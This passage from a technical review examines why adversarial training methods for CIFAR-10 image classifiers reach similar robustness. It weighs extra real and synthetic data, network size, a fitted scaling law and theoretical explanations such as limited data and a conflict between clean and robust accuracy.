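The gain could come from the extra images or from the two-stage procedure, and some of the paper's tests help to separate these explanations. Pre-training on the same images without an attack, or with an attack aimed at one particular wrong class, gave no substantial robustness, so the images alone are not enough. Removing 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10, such as breeds of dog, lowered a smaller network's robust accuracy by only 1.04 points, so the images don't need to show the same kinds of objects. When fine-tuning changed only the last layer, the network still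 scored 46.6%, slightly more than Mądry's. Its other layers were trained only on ImageNet, so features that resist attacks on one dataset can also resist them on another.

Self-supervised pre-training tests the procedure without extra images. The network first learns tasks built from the training images, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. RobustBench lists one such defence, from *Adversarial Robustness: From Self-Supervised Pre-Training to Fine-Tuning* (2020), at 51.56% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network with the same ResNet-50 design, from a public software library, scores 49.25%. Pre-training may account for only part of the 2.3-point difference, because the pre-trained entry combines three networks and the library's entry is a single network.

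Neither paper's results show what would happen if a network were trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images together in one stage, so it is unclear whether the sequence itself helps.

### Unlabelled images with predicted labels

Carmon and colleagues mixed new images with the original ones in a method called robust self-training (RST). They took 500,000 new images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10 came from. Most of that collection shows none of CIFAR-10's classes, so after removing near-copies of the test images, they used a trained classifier to pick the 50,000 most likely images for each class. An ordinary network with 96.0% clean accuracy then predicted their labels. They trained the final network with the TRADES loss on batches that were half original and half new images.

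All the networks in this table are WRN-28-10s, and the attack is PGD with 40 steps and five restarts.

| Extra images | Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | RST's settings, no early stopping | 85.8% | 50.8% |
| None | TRADES's settings, early stopping | 84.5% | 54.1% |
| 500,000 | Only the KL term on the new images | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| 500,000 | KL term and guessed labels (RST) | 89.7% | 62.5% |

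(Elsewhere the paper gives 47.5% for the first row's settings.)

Without new images, robust accuracy fell late in training under both groups of settings, while RST's did not. The fair baseline is therefore the early-stopped network, which RST beats by 8.4 points. However, that baseline used TRADES's weight decay of 0.0002, whereas RST used 0.0005. In the *Bag of Tricks* experiments, that change alone raised TRADES's robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.3 to 2.9 points. If it would have helped as much here, the images themselves add closer to six points. On the leaderboard, RST has 59.53% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 6.4 points more than TRADES, which used a deeper network.

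The last two rows differ only in the loss. Both networks were trained on the same 550,000 images, and both losses penalise unstable predictions on all of them, but only RST also trains the network to predict guessed labels for the new images. Training for stability alone on the new images added 2.4 points to the early-stopped baseline, and using the guessed labels added another 6.0. How much the extra data helps therefore depends heavily on the loss. Carmon and colleagues suggest that labels fixed in advance by an accurate network give a better signal than the robust network's own, less accurate predictions.

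The labels don't all have to be correct. Carmon and colleagues compared guessed labels with true ones on SVHN, the house-number dataset, with perturbations limited to 4/255. Training on the 73,000 core images gave 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding 531,000 images raised this to 86.0% with guessed labels and 86.4% with true labels, so guessed labels gave 96% of the gain from true ones. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar share, over 95%, on standard datasets such as CIFAR-10. In another test, Carmon and colleagues kept the labels of only 8,000 CIFAR-10 images and matched networks that had all 50,000 labels but no extra images.

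The choice of images matters more for this method than for pre-training. Using a smaller network, Carmon and colleagues replaced some or all of their selected images with random web pictures. The gain was nearly intact with about 80% relevant images, still noticeable with half, and negligible with none. Pre-training is probably less sensitive because ImageNet pictures come with their own labels, whereas this method gives a random web picture a CIFAR-10 label that is nearly always wrong.

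More images brought diminishing returns. The first 100,000 gave about half the gain of the full 500,000. But adding only 40,000 gave a lower score than adding none, probably because the settings suited a larger set. Carmon and colleagues warn against extrapolating from the trend.

### Synthetic images

Suitable photographs soon run out, so later papers generate them. The generator learns from the original training set and can then produce any number of new images. Three leaderboard networks with the WRN-70-16 design allow a comparison with real photographs:

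| Extra images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| None | 57.20% |
| Real photographs | 65.88% |
| 100 million synthetic images | 66.11% |

The first two come from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) and the third from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021). Synthetic images did as well as real ones here, but it took a very large number of them. With one million synthetic images, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports 64.25% on this design, compared with 66.58% for its network trained on extra real images. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) also matched real photographs, with 60.6% for synthetic images against RST's 59.53%.

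Surprisingly, images from a generator trained only on the 50,000 training images can improve robustness, even though the generator has no information beyond what those images contain. This may be partly because a network can't easily memorise images that rarely repeat during training, and memorisation is the best-supported cause of robust overfitting. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* reports that even unrealistic images made from random numbers could improve robustness, which fits this explanation.

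The realism of generated images also matters. Researchers measure it with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* found that diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, helped much more than an older type of generator. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), a better sampling procedure lowered the FID and raised both clean and robust accuracy. That paper's WRN-28-10 reached 67.31% robust accuracy with 20 million generated images, almost four points more than the 63.44% that *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* reached on the same design with 100 million. The 2023 paper used a better generator, but other settings may have differed too.

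The number of images is a poor description of the data, because a selected set and an unselected set can be the same size. According to *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), the one-million-image set in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* was selected from five million images by keeping the fifth that a trained classifier labelled most confidently.

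Robustness can also be improved using only the original 50,000 images. Rice and colleagues had little success with cutout and mixup, and Carmon and colleagues found that stronger random alterations of the training images helped less than early stopping. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) combined such alterations with weight averaging and gained 2.87 points without new images or a new loss. This is about a third of what extra real photographs added to the WRN-70-16.

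### Network size

A larger network can store more, but this helps only if there is enough to learn. Several papers on the leaderboard report results for more than one network size with the same kind of extra data. The networks in the ResNet-18 column are a slight variant of ResNet-18, and the figures are results under AutoAttack.

| Extra images | ResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 | WRN-106-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
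| 1 million synthetic | 56.66% | 60.75% | 64.25% | 64.64% |
| 100 million synthetic | 58.63% | 63.44% | 66.11% | – |
| Real photographs | – | 62.80% | 65.88% | – |

With extra data, going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 adds 2.7 to 3.5 points. Going from 70 layers to 106 adds only 0.4 points with one million synthetic images.

Without extra data, the gains from larger models level off sooner. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* reports 7.0 points more with WRN-34-10 than with ResNet-18, so size matters a great deal among small networks. But in *Uncovering the Limits*, going from WRN-34-20 to WRN-70-16 without extra images added only 0.3 points, and the learnable attack strategy, LAS-AT, gained 1.35 points from WRN-34-10 to WRN-70-16.

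The effects of model size and data therefore depend on each other. A team that tests a very large network on 50,000 images may conclude that size is unimportant, and a team that adds data to a ResNet-18 will see only part of the benefit of the extra data.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how model size, amount of data and image quality together affect robustness. They used the TRADES loss throughout, with a penalty weight of 5, and trained eight Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights. The training sets held 5 million to 100 million synthetic images at seven levels of quality, and the networks trained on nearly every image only once.

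They then fitted formulas to the loss on attacked test images. In one of them, N is the number of weights and D the number of training images:

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

B = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28

E = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. E is what remains when both are unlimited, and it is larger for worse images. Bartoldson and colleagues checked the formula on two sets of synthetic images that they had left out of the fit, and it predicted the losses well. A second fitted formula converts the loss to robust accuracy under 40-step PGD:

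accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

Their best network is a WRN-94-16 with 366 million weights. It trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, of which 300 million were different synthetic ones. Taking the FID as 1.65, the value for their best generator, the formula gives

L = 0.059 + 0.075 + 0.561 = 0.695

and a predicted accuracy of 73.7%. The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, which puts it first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The agreement is slightly less exact than it looks, because this PGD attack usually gives about one point more than AutoAttack.

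E makes up four-fifths of that loss, and neither a larger network nor more images of the same quality can reduce it. Doubling both N and D would take four times the computation and raise accuracy by about 1.5 points. With unlimited size and data, the accuracy predicted by the formula levels off at about 84% for images of the same quality and about 90% for perfect images.

Training the best network took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Each update takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training, mostly because of the ten attack steps. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take around 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect images, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI processors.

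The plateau is much less certain than the predictions near existing networks. Another formula from Bartoldson and colleagues, which treats image quality differently, has an E of 0.52 for perfect images, which converts to 87% accuracy instead of 90%. At 10²⁵ operations with one of their better generators, the three approaches they tried predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63, or accuracies of roughly 88%, 80% and 79%. The most optimistic approach does not include a minimum loss. All these percentages depend on a conversion from loss to accuracy that they fitted to networks with accuracies far below 90%.

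The previous record for a standard Wide ResNet was 70.69%, set by a WRN-70-16 with 267 million weights. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights on more images, and it reached 71.59%. The older network was too large for its data. Their fits suggest that when image quality is high, model size and data should increase at about the same rate.

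### Whether attacked images still show their class

One reason robust accuracy might not be able to reach 100% is that some attacked images may no longer match their labels. Under AutoAttack, the best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. GPT-4 and three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of these images. The three researchers also classified the originals.

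The human raters labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, roughly 25 percentage points less than for the originals. GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of its four raters chose the correct label, or if one chose it with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network, because the attack had produced something that looked like an object of another class. The remaining invalid images showed nothing clear.

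Assuming the people would have been right on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues note that this is close to the 90% plateau, but the match may be a coincidence, because the plateau changes considerably with the choice of formula. The attack also doesn't explain all of the 9.5 points by which the people fell short of 100%. About three of those points are due to the people misreading about a tenth of the original images. The paper acknowledges that three raters from one team are a small sample.

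Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The benchmark therefore probably understates how close the best networks are to human performance. But a ceiling near 90% is much too high to explain why so many methods score around 53%.

### Vision transformers

The networks so far are nearly all convolutional, which means they pass small filters across the image. Vision transformers instead cut the image into patches and compare the patches with one another. RobustBench lists three sizes of one transformer, XCiT, from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), all trained with extra data. From smallest to largest, they score 56.14%, 57.27% and 57.58% on CIFAR-10, so the gains from size level off here too. All three score higher than the pre-trained WRN-28-10 but lower than the WRN-28-10 trained with RST. The entries used different training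 methods and different extra images, so we can't tell from them which design is better, but they give no sign that transformers can do without extra data.

Bartoldson and colleagues leave open whether their scaling law holds for transformers or on ImageNet. They cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks also fooled people on ImageNet's larger images, so invalid images may not be limited to CIFAR-10.

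### Whether data matters more than the loss

The leaderboard has enough WRN-28-10 networks with extra data for a rough test. This table leaves out pre-trained and compressed networks.

| Extra images | AutoAttack results |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 62.80%, 60.04%, 59.66%, 59.64%, 59.53%, 56.29%, 56.03% |
| 1 million synthetic | 61.04%, 60.97%, 60.75% |
| 10 million synthetic | 63.89% |
| 20 million synthetic | 67.73%, 67.31% |
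| 100 million synthetic | 63.44% |

With one million synthetic images, three methods with different training objectives score within 0.3 points of one another. With 20 million, the decoupled KL loss leads the TRADES loss by 0.4 points. The scores with 20 million images are more than six points higher than those with one million, so the data matters far more than the loss in these results.

Results in the first row vary more, spanning 6.8 points, although all seven networks have the same design and were trained with real extra images. Some of that spread comes from other choices. Carmon and colleagues compared RST with UAT++, a very similar method that drew on the same web collection, and concluded that they couldn't rank the two losses because the networks, batch sizes and selected images all differed. MART, at 56.29%, is 3.2 points behind RST, so extra data evidently doesn't make every method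 equally good.

Training methods also matter when the data is fixed. On WRN-34-10 with no extra images, the best method beats TRADES by 5.0 points, more than half the gain that the WRN-70-16 got from extra real photographs. So the claim holds well for the choice between PGD-AT and TRADES, but less well for later improvements, many of which don't change the loss.

Some of those improvements overlap with the benefit of extra data. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) leads TRADES by 3.1 points without extra images, but with them it leads RST, which uses the TRADES loss, by only 0.5. AWP and extra images both reduce robust overfitting, so with the images AWP may have less overfitting left to reduce. Weight decay could also explain the smaller lead, because the plain TRADES network used a low value and RST did not.

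Extra data can also widen the gap between methods. Carmon and colleagues lost six points when they left out the guessed labels. A method that can't learn much from the new images falls behind one that can, even if the two would score about the same without them. The same may be true of pre-training, but none of these experiments compares several losses starting from the same pre-trained network. Nor does any of them compare a range of losses with and without extra images, using one network design and matched settings, and test all the resulting networks with AutoAttack.

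## Theoretical explanations for similar results

In the experiments so far, the choice of loss mattered less than the training data, at least for PGD-AT and TRADES. This has three possible theoretical explanations. The losses may target the same errors, the training set may be too small for any loss to do much better, or robustness may conflict with clean accuracy in a way that limits every method.

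### A shared objective

Zhang and colleagues based TRADES on a way of splitting the robust error, which is 100% minus the robust accuracy. An image adds to the robust error if the network misclassifies any point in its ball. Either the network gets the unaltered image wrong, or it gets that image right and some other point in the ball wrong, in which case the decision boundary passes through the ball. No image can do both, so

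robust error = natural error + boundary error

The leaderboard's AutoAttack figures for four of the clustered networks split as follows.

| Method | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT with early stopping | 14.66% | 31.92% | 46.58% |
| Self-adaptive training | 16.52% | 30.14% | 46.66% |
| TRADES | 15.08% | 31.84% | 46.92% |
| Learnable boundary guidance (WRN-34-10) | 11.78% | 35.36% | 47.14% |

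PGD-AT and TRADES have almost the same split between natural and boundary errors, although only TRADES has a separate term for each. Learnable boundary guidance reaches a similar total with fewer natural errors and more boundary errors.

Training can't minimise these errors directly, because a count of mistakes has no useful gradient. Each method instead minimises a surrogate loss that is large whenever the network makes a mistake. PGD-AT uses cross-entropy, which is at least log 2 (about 0.69) at any misclassified point. If the worst-case loss averages L over all images, at most a fraction L/0.69 of them can have adversarial examples.

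A similar bound holds for TRADES. If the network misclassifies the clean image, the first term of the loss is at least 0.69. If it gives the clean image's correct class a probability p above one half but misclassifies another point in the ball, the KL term is at least p log 2p + (1 − p) log 2(1 − p). With β = 6 the whole loss is then at least

−log p + 6 [ p log 2p + (1 − p) log 2(1 − p) ]

which is smallest at p ≈ 0.57, where it equals 0.62. So under either loss, every image with an adversarial example adds at least a fixed amount, and a network that brought either loss close to zero on all images would be robust on nearly all of them.

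Networks don't get that far on test images, and two losses that bound the same error can have different minima. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a line divided into stripes of width ε, whose labels alternate between two classes so that every point is within ε of the other class. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has 0% natural error but 100% robust error, while one that always gives the same answer has 50% of each.

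Now suppose a network gives each stripe's own label the probability q. The PGD-AT loss is lowest at q = 0.5, where the network has no preference. If it breaks all ties in favour of the same class, its robust error is 50%. The TRADES loss with β = 6 is

−log q + 6 (2q − 1) log( q / (1 − q) )

and is lowest at q ≈ 0.52. The network then slightly favours the correct label everywhere, so its natural error is 0% and its robust error is 100%. The two losses produce different classifiers even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

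Zhang and colleagues also prove that no tighter bound than theirs holds for every data distribution. But the proof covers only two classes, and a bound that is tight in the worst case need not give a better network on CIFAR-10. A shared objective therefore makes similar results plausible but does not guarantee them. This is consistent with the matched experiments, in which TRADES led PGD-AT by about two points.

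### Limited data

Adversarially trained networks can fit their training images almost perfectly under attack, so most of their errors come from failing to generalise. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, report a CIFAR-10 network with 47% robust accuracy on test images, about 50 points below its accuracy on attacked training images. Its clean accuracy on test images was about 87%. (Later work on robust overfitting showed that part of such a gap comes from training for too long.)

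Schmidt and colleagues studied a simple model to find out whether robust learning needs more data in principle. Each example consists of d numbers and a label y, which is +1 or −1. The numbers are y·θ plus Gaussian noise, where θ is an unknown list of d numbers of typical size 1. The noise has standard deviation σ, a small constant times d^(1/4).

Given n examples, the learner multiplies each by its label and averages them. This gives an estimate w of θ, with an error of about σ/√n in each entry. It then classifies a new example x by the sign of Σ wᵢxᵢ. The number of examples it needs depends on whether there is an attacker:

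- **Without an attacker, one example is enough.** The useful part of the sum is about d. The noise is about σ²√d, which is also proportional to d but smaller if the constant in σ is small, so the error can be below 1%.
- **An attacker who can move every number by ε makes the task harder.** The attack lowers the sum by ε Σ|wᵢ|, which is roughly εdσ/√n while the estimate is still noisy. For this to stay below d, n must exceed about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

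For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs on the order of √d times more examples than ordinary learning. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no other learning method can do much better. If every entry of the learner's best estimate of θ is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate. This centres both classes on zero, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The attacker can do this as long as n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d.

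A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values, so √d is about 55, but multiplying this by the 50,000 training images does not show that CIFAR-10 needs 2.8 million. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, and the requirement also depends on ε² and on log d, which is about 8. Photographs also don't fit the theorem's assumption that the data are Gaussian noise around two averages.

The number of examples needed for robust learning also depends heavily on the type of data. In a second model, every value is +1 or −1 before the attack. Rounding each value back to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example suffices for robust learning. MNIST images are almost black and white, and a network with a built-in thresholding layer needed far fewer of them to become robust than a network without one. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

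The theory predicts that clean accuracy will level off with fewer training images than robust accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, and found this pattern. The large gains from extra photographs on CIFAR-10 also fit the theory.

Gains from synthetic images are harder to reconcile with a strict data limit. The lower bound applies to any procedure that starts from n examples, including one that first trains a generator on them. Generated images raised robust accuracy on a WRN-70-16 by almost nine points, to 66%. If the generator was trained only on the original 50,000 images, those images contained enough information to reach at least 66%, so methods that scored 53% had not reached the limit of the data. They may still have reached the limit of what their training procedures could extract from it.

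Generalisation bounds approach the same gap from another direction, by limiting how much worse a network can do on new images than on its training images. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, derive a bound on the robust test loss that has roughly this form:

robust training loss + a · (squared size of the weights) + b · (curvature of the loss) + constant

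Here a and b are positive numbers, and the curvature is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. According to the bound, flatter losses should generalise better. Training with a penalty on the curvature in the network's last layer tested this prediction. It reached 48.9% robust accuracy on ImageNet, 2.7 points above the best baseline, and matched or beat the best baselines on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The gains from adversarial weight perturbation, which also flattens the loss, are consistent with the prediction.

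The bound has the same form for PGD-AT and TRADES, so it offers the same explanation for why both overfit. But it limits the average loss of randomly perturbed networks, up to a constant and an approximation error, so it doesn't predict the accuracy of either method.

### A conflict between clean and robust accuracy

More data would not remove a conflict between accuracy and robustness that lies in the task itself. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) construct such a task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature has a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

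With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each feature is almost useless alone, but their average has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of this average has 99.9% accuracy. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 shifts the average to −0.03 times the label, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. The same attack can't flip the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

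No classifier can combine the advantages of both. The attack gives a positive example the weak features of a negative one. A typical attacked positive example, with a strong feature of +1, then looks exactly like one of the rare clean negative examples whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that classifies the rare clean examples correctly must misclassify the attacked ones, which are 19 times as common (95% against 5%). Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean error δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ in this case. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 19% when clean accuracy is 99%, or 76% when it is 96%.

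In this model, every method that learned to resist the attack would rely on the strong feature and score 95%. Of the three explanations, this one comes closest to predicting equal scores. If CIFAR-10 had a fixed set of robust features and all the methods had found them, the methods would all level off at the same robustness.

Some evidence suggests that robust networks ignore useful features. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) removed fine detail from CIFAR-10 images. At one level of filtering, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 94.43% to 80.58%, while an adversarially trained network's fell only from 81.98% to 80.71%. Huang and colleagues attribute the robust network's lower clean accuracy to its limited use of fine detail. However, fine detail doesn't correspond exactly to the weak features in the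 model. A network trained normally on heavily filtered images had 92.03% clean accuracy but only 0.05% under 20-step PGD, so coarse features can be fragile too.

Other results show that the methods scoring around 53% had not reached an unavoidable limit. In robust self-training, extra photographs raised both clean and robust accuracy, whereas more data would not change a limit set by the task. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when the training set was small, especially on MNIST. It reduced clean accuracy only as the training set grew.

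The conflict also depends on how one defines robustness. In the example above, if the attacker can move each feature by only 0.01, the average of the weak features keeps a mean of 0.02 times the label. A classifier that uses this average then has 97.7% robust accuracy and beats the strong feature on both standard and robust accuracy.

On real images, a fixed limit on perturbation size may be too large for some pictures and unnecessarily small for others. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) sets a separate training limit for each image. On CIFAR-10, this gave robustness similar to the adversarial-training baseline's and higher clean accuracy. Many of the images given small limits were ambiguous, and larger changes visibly turned them into another class. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some of AutoAttack's images no longer fit their labels, and they argue that attacks should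 produce only images that still do.

When data is scarce, adversarial training can even lower robust accuracy. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) prove this in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* for a linear classifier with fewer training examples than features. One feature determines the label, with values of +r/2 and −r/2 for the two classes, and the others are noise. The attacker changes only the useful feature. Training on attacked examples moves the two classes closer together along that feature, so the classifier relies on it less and on the noise more. The weight on the useful feature, relative to the noise, is proportional to r − 2ε, where ε is the largest change the attacker can make during training. With r = 12, raising ε from 0 to 4.5 cuts this relative weight to a quarter. The classifier's natural error then rises by more than its sensitivity to the attack falls.

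Clarysse and colleagues observed the same reversal on subsets of CIFAR-10 when the attacker could cover a 2 × 2 square of pixels. Adversarial training gave lower robust accuracy than ordinary training on small subsets and higher robust accuracy on large ones, so a training method can help or hurt robustness depending on the amount of data. The result is weak evidence about the 8/255 limit, because an ℓ∞ attack may barely change the features that define the class. On the full dataset, adversarial training clearly helps against ℓ∞ attacks.

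### Whether networks fail on the same images

If the difficulty lies mostly in the data, different networks should fail on many of the same images. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, attacked 17 robust networks with Auto-PGD, using the DLR loss, on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images:

| Result under attack | Images |
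|---|---|
| All 17 networks correct | 3,319 |
| Some correct, some wrong | 4,210 |
| All 17 networks wrong | 2,471 |

The networks' average robust accuracy under this attack was about 56%. If they failed independently, we would expect all 17 to classify fewer than one image correctly. In fact, their successes and failures overlapped heavily, and the overlap depended on the class. The images that every network got right were mostly vehicles and horses, while those that every network got wrong were mostly birds, cats, deer and dogs.

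The overlap is still far from complete. The networks' scores ranged from 47% to 64%, so if the images had the same order of difficulty for every network, the networks would disagree on about 1,700 images. They disagreed on 4,210. An average pair disagreed on between 5% and 22% of the test set, depending on how evenly the networks split on those images. That range includes the 10% assumed earlier for the paired comparison of early-stopped PGD-AT and TRADES. However, some of the 17 networks used extra data and their scores differed, so the study doesn't show how much two networks with equal scores overlap.

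Improving a network's robustness can also introduce new failures. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, count an image as a "robustness negative flip" if no attack on it fools the old network but at least one fools the new network, with each network attacked separately. In their tests, image classifiers that were more robust overall were still fooled on some images where their predecessors had resisted attack. A small overall gain can therefore be the net result of many images changing in each direction.

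Evidence that robust networks learn similar internal features is mixed. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with different architectures come to ignore many of the same changes to an image. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, found that more robust networks had more similar internal features on ImageNet, but not consistently on CIFAR-10. Their networks' predictions on unaltered images also agreed less often as robustness increased. Some of this is expected, because more robust networks make more mistakes on unaltered images and so have more opportunities to disagree. But agreement was also well below the maximum their accuracies allowed. These networks were trained against ℓ2 attacks, so the results may not apply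 exactly to the 8/255 limit.

### Why none of the explanations predicts equal scores

Limited data is the explanation that best fits the experiments, provided it covers how well a method uses its training images as well as how many it has. It accounts for the gap in robustness between training and test images, the gains from training on extra photographs, and much of the overlap in the methods' failures. The methods' shared objective helps to explain why changing the loss alone usually has a small effect. The conflict between robustness and clean accuracy explains part of the accuracy that robust networks lose on unaltered images, but there is little evidence that it determines the similar level of robustness these methods reach.

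A common limit would produce equal scores only if every method reached it. On WRN-34-10 without extra data, the best method scores 5 points more than TRADES, so most methods have not reached it. The theorems give either inequalities with unknown constants or exact results for artificial data, and neither can be used to predict whether a method will score 53% or 58%.

Explaining equal scores requires a more specific theory. Two networks score the same when the number of images that only the first gets right equals the number that only the second gets right. Robust networks disagree on thousands of images, and none of these theories describes which of them a network trained with a particular loss will classify correctly.
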